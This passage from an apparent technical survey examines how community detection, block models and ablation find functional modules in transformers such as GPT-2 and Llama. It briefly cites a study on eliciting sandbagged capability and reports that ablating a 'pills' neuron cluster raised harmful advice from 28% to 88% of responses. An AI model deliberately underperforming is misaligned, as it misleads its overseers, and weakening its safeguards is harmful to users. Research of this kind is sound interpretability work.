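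Σⱼ (wᵢ · rⱼ − wₖ · rⱼ)²

This is the squared distance between two rows of M, so it doesn't depend on A, and k-means can use it without a latent model.

However, the dependence between edges gets worse. GPT-2 small has 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers, and 57 million numbers determine all of their connections, so a likelihood that treats the connections as independent counts each number about eleven times.

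The exact form also requires signed, unthresholded connections. Suppose a stream has two dimensions, with three writers of length 1 at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, and three readers of the same length at the same angles. Each cell below lists a writer's connections to the three readers in order.

| Writer | Signed connections | Absolute values | 1 if above 0.75, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
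| 60° | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 120° | −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

With the signs kept, the middle row is the sum of the other two, so two dimensions are enough. The other versions have no such relation and need three. In a large network, taking absolute values or applying a threshold can create many extra dimensions that the network doesn't have.

### Scoring connections between attention heads

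Most work on transformer graphs uses attention heads as nodes. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier ones, then copies values from the positions that match best. Three separate matrices read the queries, keys and values from the residual stream, and a fourth writes the result back. An earlier head can therefore affect a later head's queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call these effects Q-, K- and V-composition.

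The connection between two heads is a whole matrix, so a graph needs a score that reduces it to one number. If W is the matrix with which one component writes and R the matrix with which another reads, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Elhage and colleagues introduced this as the composition score for pairs of heads. Wang extends it to neurons and to the matrices that handle input and output tokens, and calls it the coupling coefficient.

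C² is an average of the squared cosines between the directions the writer uses and the directions the reader uses, weighted towards stronger directions. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine between the write vector and the read vector. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so if the vector points in a random direction, each of them averages 1/d. The squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one therefore also averages 1/d, and this is the chance level of C². In GPT-2 small it is 0.0013, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

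Multiplying either matrix by a constant does not change the score, which is a clear advantage for graphs because it removes the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit's weights. But the score also discards signs, and a component with almost no effect can score as high as a crucial one.

By this measure, neurons and heads look very different. Wang counted 140,927 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small with a C of at least 0.2, while chance would produce about 14. These connections seem to matter when the model runs. In the 2,066 pairs with a C of at least 0.5, the two neurons' activations on ordinary text had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But the 140,927 pairs are only about one in 4,400, and most of the rest closely follow the chance distribution, so a block model of all neuron pairs would mostly fit noise.

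Structure is widespread among attention heads. In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs have K-composition scores at least two standard deviations above chance, and 34% have scores at least two below. In a randomly initialised network, each share is about 2%.

For heads, C² is also an inner product, between a table describing what one head writes and a table describing what the other reads. In GPT-2 small, each table has 295,296 free entries and there are only 144 heads, so the exact model places no real limit on the head graph. A good fit with five or ten dimensions would therefore be a discovery about the heads.

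Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strong directions can dominate C. Their projection kernel gives equal weight to all 64 directions that a head can use. They tested both scores on 36 heads with known roles, most of them from a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". They ranked pairs of heads by each score and measured how well the top of the ranking picked out the 36 heads. The projection kernel reached 0.395, compared with 0.265 for C. A random ranking would get roughly 0.25, only slightly less than C, because a quarter of all heads are in the set.

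They also compared heads by the directions they read from or write to, whether or not one connects to the other. A pair with the same role scored higher than another pair about 81% of the time. This suggests that the weights contain groups of heads with shared roles, and the comparison didn't require fitting a latent model. Depth may explain part of the result, though, because the name-copying heads in the IOI circuit are mostly in late layers, and Wang notes that nearby layers share more of the residual stream's geometry.

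### Communities in the head graph of GPT-2 small

So many pairs of heads differ from chance that Wang needed a stricter standard for drawing an edge. He compared each score with the median and spread of scores for the same type of composition between heads the same number of layers apart, and kept those that stood out, with an expected false discovery rate of at most 5%. This controls for distance between layers, as modelling physical distance did in the retina, so nearness alone can't produce an edge. Of 28,512 candidate edges, three for each ordered pair of heads, 1,051 passed.

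For community detection, he merged the three types of composition and ignored the direction of the links. A link between two heads has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, equal to the number of types that passed. The largest connected piece has 133 heads and 717 links, so the other 11 heads get no community. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids this problem in graphs built from activity by linking every head to the heads most similar to it.

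Wang then used the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for maximising modularity. It starts with every node in its own group, moves single nodes between groups as long as Q rises, merges each group into one node, and repeats. It found five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, and this division had a Q of 0.283. Each community spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so the algorithm wasn't just dividing the network by depth.

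A Q of 0.283 is weak evidence by itself, because standard approximations give about 0.27 or 0.28 for the best partition of a random graph with this many nodes and links, ignoring link weights. The stability of the result is more persuasive. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the other partitions' agreement with the first averaged 0.84 and was never below 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. In a random graph, one would expect many different partitions to score about equally well.

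The best evidence comes from induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated passage. Suppose a text contains "blue kettle" and later "blue" again. At the position of "kettle", a previous-token head in an early layer has recorded that the word before it was "blue". At the second "blue", an induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to "kettle" and raises the probability that "kettle" comes next. This is K-composition, because the record reaches the induction head through its keys.

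Wang identified GPT-2 small's five strongest induction heads from their behaviour. All five were in the same community in every run, along with two of the three heads that copy names in the IOI circuit. Five heads picked at random would all land in one community about once in 440 tries. The community also contains a known previous-token head. For each of the five induction heads, this head has the highest K-composition score of any possible writer.

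### Ablating the induction community

To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The model can't predict the first block but can copy the second, so the difference in loss between the blocks measures how well it copies. He ablated heads by replacing the content each head had gathered with its average, and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

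| Heads ablated | Number | Copying removed | Median of random sets | Worst random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Previous-token head and the rest | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The 94.7% figure is less surprising than it looks, since ablating any group that contains the five induction heads will do far more damage than ablating a random one. The row with 25 heads is more interesting. Ablating the previous-token head alone or the other 24 heads alone has a small effect, but ablating all 25 removes 72.9% of copying. Wang concludes that the community includes backup machinery that tests of single heads miss. This is plausible, but the random sets didn't have to include the previous-token head. The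 effect of ablating the 24 heads alone falls within the range of their random sets, so a fairer comparison would ablate the previous-token head together with 24 random heads.

The community probably does more than copy. Ablating it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which makes the correct next token about 40% less probable on average. Some of this increase may come from removing the copying, since copying also helps predict ordinary text. Wang chose this community because its function was known beforehand, and didn't investigate what the other four do.

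He repeated the experiment on five more models, using two sets of random controls. One set matched the community's number of heads in each layer as closely as possible. The other matched only the community's total number of heads, and drew on heads outside the community.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads ablated | Community ablated | Controls matched by layer | Controls matched by size |
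|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(Above 100%, the model predicts the repeated block worse than the first one.)

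GPT-2 medium provides the strongest support. Ablating only its five best-known induction heads hardly affects copying, but ablating a community with an eighth of the model's heads removes nearly all copying, while ablating random sets has almost no effect. GPT-Neo provides no support, because random ablations also destroy copying there. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads, and half of the heads in the layer-matched controls came from the community itself. The model can still copy without 443 heads from outside the community, so the boundary has some meaning, but a group that large doesn't make the model much easier to study.

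### Strong connections that do nothing

Wang stresses that his map shows possible communication, not which connections a model uses on a given text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures how much this matters. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its neurons with more interpretable features, and computed all of the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total. They estimated each virtual weight's effect on the model's predictions and, for samples of them, also measured whether removing the weight raised or lowered the loss.

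Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output makes "utions" more likely, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection exists because thousands of tokens share a 256-dimensional stream. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, while removing connections by size raised it much more.

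A latent model fitted to virtual weights has to fit these useless connections as well as the useful ones, so it may mostly learn how the stream is compressed. Clustering algorithms have the same problem. Estimating each connection's effect would help both methods, but it requires running the transformer on data.

### Two directions that copying depends on

Wang's second experiment comes closer to a low-dimensional latent model. For every direction in the stream, he summed its C² with all the matrices that heads use to read and write, and with the input and output token matrices. The directions with the highest totals are the eigenvectors of a single matrix. From the top ten, he picked the two whose tie to position in the text was strongest relative to their tie to token identity, since induction depends on position.

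Deleting these two directions removed between 82% and 96% of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. So a few dimensions computed mostly from weights can identify something that a known function depends on, although in the Pythia models the information about position came from activations. But choosing the directions relied on knowing what induction requires. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two directions with the highest totals removed only 46% of copying, compared with 95.8% for the two chosen by position.

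The deletion was also far from specific. In the three Pythia models, it raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so these models can have kept little of their ability. These directions are better described as shared infrastructure than as a module.

### Weight graphs and activity graphs of the same heads

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used methods from brain research to build two graphs on the same heads. The weight graph uses the size of RW for each type of composition without dividing by the sizes of R and W, so heads with large weights have strong edges to many others. The activity graph correlates how strongly heads write to the stream over tens of thousands of tokens, after controlling for the stream's overall size.

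Llama-3.1-8B provided a test with a known answer. It uses grouped-query attention, in which the 32 heads in each layer form groups of four that share key and value matrices. Li and colleagues predicted that both graphs would reflect these groups.

In the weight graph, heads from the same group had almost identical incoming connections for K- and V-composition, with cosine similarities of 0.997 and 0.995. The paper attributes this to the shared matrices. For Q-composition, the similarity was 0.981 within groups and 0.958 between them. The paper treats this result as informative, but the shared key matrix also enters the formula for Q-composition, so some of the difference may follow from the architecture too.

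The results from activity depend less on the formula. Correlations were about twice as strong within groups as between groups in the same layer (0.360 vs. 0.176). Li and colleagues ran Louvain only on the activity graph. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads were in the same community, compared with 68.5% when they shuffled the groups within each layer. The effect is real but modest, and the groups were already known from the architecture.

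They also compared communities in GPT-2 small's activity graph with the 26 heads and seven roles of the published IOI circuit. Agreement was between 0.37 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.17 when they shuffled the roles among the heads and 0.05 in a network with random weights. Heads with the same role therefore tend to be active on the same text. This supports using activity to find roles, but it doesn't show that the same roles are visible in the weight graph.

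The two graphs have surprisingly little in common. Li and colleagues correlated the strength of each connection in the weight graph with the correlation between the same two heads' activity:

| Model | All layers | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.03 | not given | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | not given | −0.07 |

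Even the highest correlation, 0.40, means that one graph explains only 16% of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch may come from the undivided weight scores, and activity can correlate because of shared input. Still, a partition that fits one graph well may not fit the other. The choice of edge can matter even within one kind of graph. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses two interaction scores for the same heads, and its visualisations show one graph as broadly connected and the other as more locally clustered.

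### What a latent model would have to add

Louvain maximises modularity, which is equivalent to fitting a very restricted block model. On GPT-2 small's weights, it still grouped all five induction heads with the previous-token head that supplies them. A latent model that only finds the same community would give no reason to prefer it to Louvain. Much of the success came from the earlier steps, in which Wang scored the connections and chose which to keep, and a latent model could use the same scores.

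There is still plenty of structure for a latent model to find. The previous-token head and the induction heads do different jobs, but Louvain puts them in the same group. A directed block model with a separate table for each type of composition could separate them and show that one group writes into the other's keys. Wang's graph is merged and undirected, so it no longer contains this information. A simpler alternative to the latent model is to rank the components that write into each induction head, which also puts the previous-token head at the top.

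Mixed membership could help with heads that do several jobs. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses names in the IOI circuit and also behaves like an induction head, but Louvain can assign it to only one community. The strongest result would be to find a group of heads with no known function that Louvain splits or misses, and to show by ablation what the group does.

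## Graphs built from activity instead of weights

Even a good clustering method may miss modules in a weight graph if weights are the wrong data. Weights show which units could influence one another. An activity graph, built by running the network on data, shows which units respond to the same inputs or affect the same outputs. If the weights are the problem, a better graph would help more than a latent-space model.

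In the shop example, changing the graph can serve the same purpose as using a latent-space model. In the graph of who serves whom, a search for dense groups can't separate the assistants from the customers. In a graph that links people who spend the same hours in the shop, the assistants form a dense module that any clustering method would find. But two assistants who work alternate shifts aren't linked, even though they do the same job. Clustering an activity graph finds units that are active at the same time, and these aren't necessarily the units with the same role.

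The simplest activity graph comes from neuroscience, where two brain regions are functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (2026) applies this to the units of a layer. The edge between two units is the cosine similarity of their activations over many inputs.

### Shared causes and shared effects

Two units can be alike in what drives them (upstream similarity) or in what they influence (downstream similarity). Lange and colleagues measured both in the same networks, with two measures of each kind:

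- **Covariance (upstream):** the two activations vary together across inputs.
- **Input sensitivity (upstream):** small changes to the same pixels change both activations.
- **Output sensitivity (downstream):** small changes to either activation change the same output scores.
- **Loss Hessian (downstream):** the effect of one activation on the training loss depends on the value of the other.

They used each measure with and without normalisation, which gave eight versions. They trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, on handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. They then clustered every layer by maximising modularity under each measure.

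The two upstream measures gave similar clusters, and so did the two downstream measures, but upstream and downstream clusters had little in common. The agreement between upstream measures appeared only with training, whereas much of the agreement between downstream measures was already present in untrained networks. Training made upstream and downstream clusters only slightly more similar.

This is less surprising if one writes the measures out for a very simple network. Suppose there is one hidden layer and no activation function. Let wᵢ be the list of weights into hidden unit i, and vᵢ the list of weights out of it. Then

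input sensitivity similarity = |wᵢ · wⱼ|

output sensitivity similarity = |vᵢ · vⱼ|

The two formulas use different weights, so only training could make them agree. In this example the weights alone determine both measures, so activity and weights aren't always competing sources of data.

A role group needs both kinds of similarity, since its members have the same pattern of incoming and outgoing connections. Clustering by only one kind can group units that share a source but use it differently.

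Dropout raised modularity more than L1 or L2 regularisation did, though Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower modularity. The number of clusters hardly changed. They conclude that dropout makes units near copies of one another, so a high score on an activity graph can come from redundancy, as it can on a weight graph. They also doubt that modularity's chance term suits graphs of similarities, partly because it ignores how similarities constrain each other. For example, if one unit's activations correlate at 0.9 with those of two others, those two must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more.

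### Neurons that matter on the same prompts

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, built a much larger activity graph from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Its nodes are the neurons outside the attention heads. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on ten million prompts, which are pieces of text for it to continue. At the last token of each prompt, give every neuron the score |h · ∂log p/∂h|, where h is its activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. This roughly estimates how much the prediction depends on the neuron. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
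2. Link two neurons if they make the top five on the same prompts unusually often. The edge weight is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which their joint appearances exceed what their separate frequencies predict. Drop pairs with a z-score below 8 or fewer than five joint appearances.
3. Group the neurons with the Leiden algorithm, a refinement of Louvain, at six resolutions.
4. Remove 17 "always on" neurons, which make the top five on more than 20% of prompts. Keep groups of up to 128 neurons and test them on another ten million prompts.

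The correction for frequency matters because common neurons often appear together by chance. If two neurons each appear on 1% of the prompts, we expect them to appear together on about 1,000 prompts by chance, and a z-score of 8 requires about 1,250. For two neurons that each appear on 0.1%, the expected number is 10, and a z-score of 8 requires about 35.

The Leiden algorithm here maximises

Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − γ) · [i and j are in the same group]

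This is modularity with a constant γ in place of the chance term. Adding a neuron to a group raises the group's score only if the neuron's average edge weight to the members is above γ, so higher values of γ give smaller, tighter groups. The six values double from 32 to 1,024.

The tests measure how far an ablation moves the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. Their scale is the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. At 0.7, the tokens that the model originally expected have become about half as probable on average. A community explains a prompt if three conditions hold for at least one set of the layers it spans:

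- **Necessity:** setting its neurons in those layers to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Layer necessity:** setting all neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, also gives at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** setting all neurons in those layers to zero, except the community and the always-on ones, gives at most 0.2.

To check the scores, the team looked for neurons that earlier work had tied to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 tied to addition and 14 of the 15 tied to questions about weekdays.

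### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Of the prompts it explains, 99.7% end in "an". Its six main neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating these six gave a median divergence of 4.99. The ablation changed the model's continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". When Shilov and colleagues kept only these six neurons and four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

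Ablating the six alone did more damage than ablating every neuron in their layers except the always-on ones, an ablation that gave 3.15. Presumably the other neurons favour words that would be plausible without the article, and the six have to outweigh them.

The team then kept all the other neurons in the six layers switched off, again except the always-on ones, and removed members of the community in every possible combination:

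| Members removed | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Someone who ablated these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting, but not every community shows it. In a community of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

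No method that groups units within a single layer could have found the six neurons together. The group may still be detectable from the weights, since neurons that promote the same words could write similar vectors to the residual stream. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities reinforce one or two shared directions across layers. If so, comparing write vectors might find those communities without any data.

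Other communities handle a range of tasks:

| Function | Neurons | Layers | Text | Prediction before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" | 9 | 9 | Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there | are → is |
| Detect a plural -s | 9 | 7 | Finally, some NGOs | are → leaders |
| Add | 8 | 2 | are 43 active cases (40 at the border and | three → four |
| Multiply | 42 | 4 | Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x | 47 → 43 |

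### How much the communities explain

Together, the communities explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of held-out prompts. Explaining one layer is a weak requirement for a model with 32 layers. Coverage falls to 8.7% when a single community has to explain four layers at once, and to 3.3% when it has to explain twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons explain at least one layer's contribution on 6.7% of prompts.

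With thousands of communities and many sets of layers to try, some groups will pass by luck. The scores also select neurons with large effects, which makes it easier to pass an ablation test. Shilov and colleagues controlled for both by shuffling neurons between communities within each layer, so every community kept its size and its layers. The baseline of about 3% that they give next to the 10.3% comes from a smaller experiment with one million prompts, where the real communities covered 9.94% and the shuffled ones 2.91%. The grouping itself therefore adds about seven percentage points.

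The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons, with the same clustering method throughout:

| Score for each neuron | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone, three versions | 2.53% to 2.74% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Communities based on activation alone did slightly worse than the shuffled ones, whose neurons were selected partly by gradients. So running the model on data isn't enough. The useful information is mostly about how neurons affect the output, and activation adds to it. This qualifies the diagnosis that weights are the wrong data, because activation, the most obvious kind of activity data, did badly too.

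A language model sorted the communities found at γ = 256 into types. Of these communities, 42% handle common phrases such as "each other" and 20% suppress particular words. Only 3% handle grammar, but they account for 15% of the prompts that the communities explain. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, account for 3% of the prompts. Some labels may be wrong, but most of what the method finds seems local and simple.

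The method uses data only from the last token, so it misses a neuron that processes a number earlier in the text for a later sum. Its results also depend on the choice of prompts, and the team added about half a million prompts chosen partly for behaviours known to depend on few neurons. A behaviour that the method doesn't find may still depend on a small group of neurons.

The most important limit here is that each neuron can belong to only one community at a given resolution. A neuron with two functions is placed in only one group, and two groups that share many neurons may merge or break up. Pooling all six resolutions partly overcomes this limit, covering 10.3% of prompts compared with 5.7% for the best single resolution. The gain shows that one partition isn't enough, but it could mean either that groups overlap or that small groups sit inside larger ones.

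These results show that clustering can find functional modules in a large language model if the graph has suitable edges. The study didn't cluster the weights of the same neurons, so the modules may be present in the weights too.

### Grouping neurons and texts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, skip the graph between neurons and work with a table of neurons against texts. Each entry is a neuron's average absolute activation on one text, standardised so that neurons are comparable. The method divides neurons and texts into K groups each and pairs them up, so a module consists of some neurons and the texts that activate them. It maximises the product of two quantities:

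- the mean activation of neurons on the texts in their own module
- a balance score, the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts

The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to its best module, then one text at a time, until nothing changes. The team ran it on three Qwen2.5 models and 7,000 texts from seven categories, such as coding, mathematics and translation, and kept 1,400 for testing. The table shows the results for the largest model with ten modules. Accuracy is how often a simple classifier correctly predicts a text's category from the average activation of each module, where guessing gives 14%.

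| Method | Objective (millions) | Mean activation | Balance (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 13.1 | 0.64 | 20.6 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 12.5 | 0.62 | 20.1 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 9.8 | 0.52 | 18.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral clustering | 1.3 | 0.38 | 3.4 | 61.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 16.9 | 0.52 | 32.3 | 64.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | 25.2 | 0.70 | 35.9 | 75.4% |

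The objective is a poor basis for comparison because only the new method is designed to maximise it. Most of the new method's lead over k-means comes from balance, where it scores 74% higher, compared with 10% for mean activation. Accuracy is a fairer measure, and on it the new method beats the best alternative by two percentage points. Yu and colleagues also ran some of the slower baselines on 10,000 averages of neurons instead of the neurons themselves, which may have lowered those baselines' scores.

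Even good accuracy shows only that the modules' activity reflects what a text is about. Neurons can be active on mathematical text without doing any mathematics, and the study has no ablations to distinguish neurons that do mathematics from those that are only active on such text.

The one-to-one pairing also rules out a pattern like b3. If some neurons are active on both coding and mathematics, the method must pair them with only one. A block model of the same table could put them in their own group, with a high mean activation on both kinds of text.

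Another study did test its groups by intervention and got a negative result. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used whole weight matrices of Llama 2 models as nodes. They pruned the models separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of each matrix survived. They had ChatGPT list the skills each question needs, and linked two matrices strongly if the same skills relied on both. The Louvain algorithm then found communities of matrices with distinct mixes of skills.

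If these communities were functional modules, fine-tuning the one that matches a skill should help more than fine-tuning a random set of matrices of the same size. Fine-tuning the matching community changed the weights more than fine-tuning the random set but gave no clear gain in accuracy, and fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. This is weak evidence about groups of neurons, because a weight matrix contains millions of weights and probably serves many functions. But it shows that communities with statistically distinct skills can fail a test of function.

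### Groups of features

Neurons may be the wrong nodes if networks spread each feature over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a long list. Deng, Hu and colleagues built graphs from such features in Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025). For each prompt, they linked features in adjacent layers whose activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected piece of the remaining graph as a module.

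To test the modules, they ablated one and amplified another. When they ablated the China module and amplified the Nigeria module, the model answered "English" to a question about China's language. The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

| Task | Change the subject | Change the question | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
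| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The method doesn't need a clustering algorithm, because a strict threshold and the removal of common features already split the graph. Deng and colleagues chose by hand which modules represent a country or a question, partly based on the effects of ablation, so the success rates apply to selected modules.

Attribution graphs record causes directly. Their nodes are the tokens, neurons or features that mattered for a particular output, and their edges estimate how much each contributed to the next. Researchers have usually grouped the nodes by hand, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model do it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use spectral clustering instead. For two neurons, let a be the similarity of the input tokens that drive them and b the similarity of their effects on the outputs, with negative values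 set to zero. The edge weight on one prompt is

2ab / (a + b)

This harmonic mean handles mismatches between upstream and downstream similarity because it is high only if both are high. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. The resulting clusters are close to role groups, but they are defined by causes and effects instead of weights.

Arora and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a cluster related to capital cities changed the answer to "Texas", and ablating one related to Dallas and Texas cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect on the top answers. In another experiment, the model gave harmful advice about leftover pills in 28% of its responses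 to one prompt, and in 88% after the researchers ablated a cluster of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills".

Spectral clustering can thus find groups with shared roles and clear effects when the edges measure how similar those roles are. A latent-space model would have to improve on this. One obvious place to improve is the number of clusters, which Arora and colleagues set by hand.

### Where a latent model could enter

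It is unclear whether anyone has fitted a block model to activations, sparse-autoencoder features or attribution graphs. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) compares several ways to find communities in graphs of correlated activations, but it lists only versions of Leiden and Infomap, another standard community-detection method.

The data behind Shilov and colleagues' graph form a bipartite graph, with prompts on one side, neurons on the other, and an edge wherever a neuron is in the top five for a prompt. Counting how often two neurons appear for the same prompt turns this into a shared-neighbour graph between neurons. Larremore and colleagues found that this step can hide groups that a bipartite block model recovers. For instance, Leiden may merge neurons that matter on both legal and French texts with those that matter on only one of the two.

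Gerlach, Peixoto and Altmann (2017), in *A network approach to topic models*, provide a template for modelling the bipartite graph directly. Their data are documents and words, and a topic is a set of words that tend to appear in the same documents. They show that a classic topic model is a special case of the mixed-membership block model. It expects word w to appear in document d as part of topic r this many times:

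η_d · η_w · θ_dr · φ_wr

Here η_d is the length of the document, η_w the overall frequency of the word, θ_dr the share of topic r in the document, and φ_wr the share of the word's uses that belong to topic r. Gerlach and colleagues extend the model to group the documents as well, and use nested priors to choose the number of groups. For a language model, prompts would replace documents and neurons would replace words.

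The frequency η_w serves the same purpose as degree correction and as the z-score in Shilov and colleagues' graph. But a z-score depends on both the strength of a link and the amount of evidence for it. In the earlier example, a pair of common neurons that coincided 1.25 times as often as expected by chance had a z-score of 8, and so did a pair of rare neurons that coincided 3.5 times as often. With ten times as many prompts, the same two ratios would give z-scores of about 25, so a given γ would mean something different. A block model estimates the ratio itself, and more data only make that estimate more certain.

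The shares φ_wr let a neuron belong to several communities instead of only one. A neuron with 70% of its appearances on words after "an" and 30% on something else would have memberships of 0.7 and 0.3. The nested priors would also allow small groups inside larger ones without pooling six separate partitions.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives the training objective of a sparse autoencoder from a topic model in which each feature is a topic. On this view, interpretability researchers have already been fitting latent models with overlapping membership for years. But sparse autoencoders explain activations, and the comparison of neuron scores suggests that effects on the output are more useful than activations for finding modules.

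Fitting the model would take a lot of computation, because five neurons in each of 30 layers make 150 edges per prompt, or 1.5 billion edges for ten million prompts. The fly network that Cho fitted has 2.7 million connections. One million prompts gave almost the same coverage as ten million, so a tenth of the data might be enough. The top-five rule also breaks the assumption that edges are independent given the groups, because a neuron can enter the top five only by displacing another.

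## How to test latent models fairly against clustering

To show that a latent model found a functional module that clustering missed, a study must establish two things about the same group of units. First, ablating the group disrupts one identifiable computation and leaves others mostly intact. Second, no clustering method given the same graph and the same amount of tuning returns nearly the same group. Both results should hold when the model is refitted from a new starting point and, where possible, when the network is retrained. It is unclear whether any study has met this standard.

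Weaker results are much easier to get. Two methods rarely divide a large graph in the same way, so a new partition proves little by itself. Beating the n-cut on role groups also proves little, because co-clustering can find those groups without a latent model.

### Why a better likelihood is not enough

A high likelihood means that the groups predict the edges, but they can do so without having distinct roles in the network's computation. Suppose a layer has 256 ReLU units, each with 256 incoming weights drawn from the same normal distribution. For a random half of the units, we can multiply the incoming weights and biases by ten and divide the outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's function. A weighted block model that separates the two halves then describes the incoming weights in about 77,000 fewer bits than a model with one group, while listing which units belong to each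 half takes only about 256 bits.

Description length only protects against groups that arose by chance, and these groups really are in the weights. Testing on held-out weights doesn't help either, because the two halves would predict them very well. Normalising the units removes this particular pattern, but units that are silent on all real data could also have distinctive weights, and normalising doesn't remove those.

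Likelihoods can also differ when two methods find the same groups. Peixoto and Kirkley (2022), in *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, generated graphs that suit modularity perfectly. Modularity maximisation and the nested block model found exactly the same groups, but the nested model gave a longer description of the graphs.

### No free lunch, and labels that don't fit

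Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) proved in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that no community detection method is best in general. By their no-free-lunch theorem, all methods are equally accurate when their accuracy is averaged over every possible problem, where a problem is any graph paired with any partition that counts as correct.

For a given graph, the proof averages over every possible partition, treating each as the correct answer equally often. Whatever a method returns is therefore exactly right once, nearly right a few times and wrong the rest of the time. If the accuracy measure doesn't favour any partition in advance, the total score is the same for every method.

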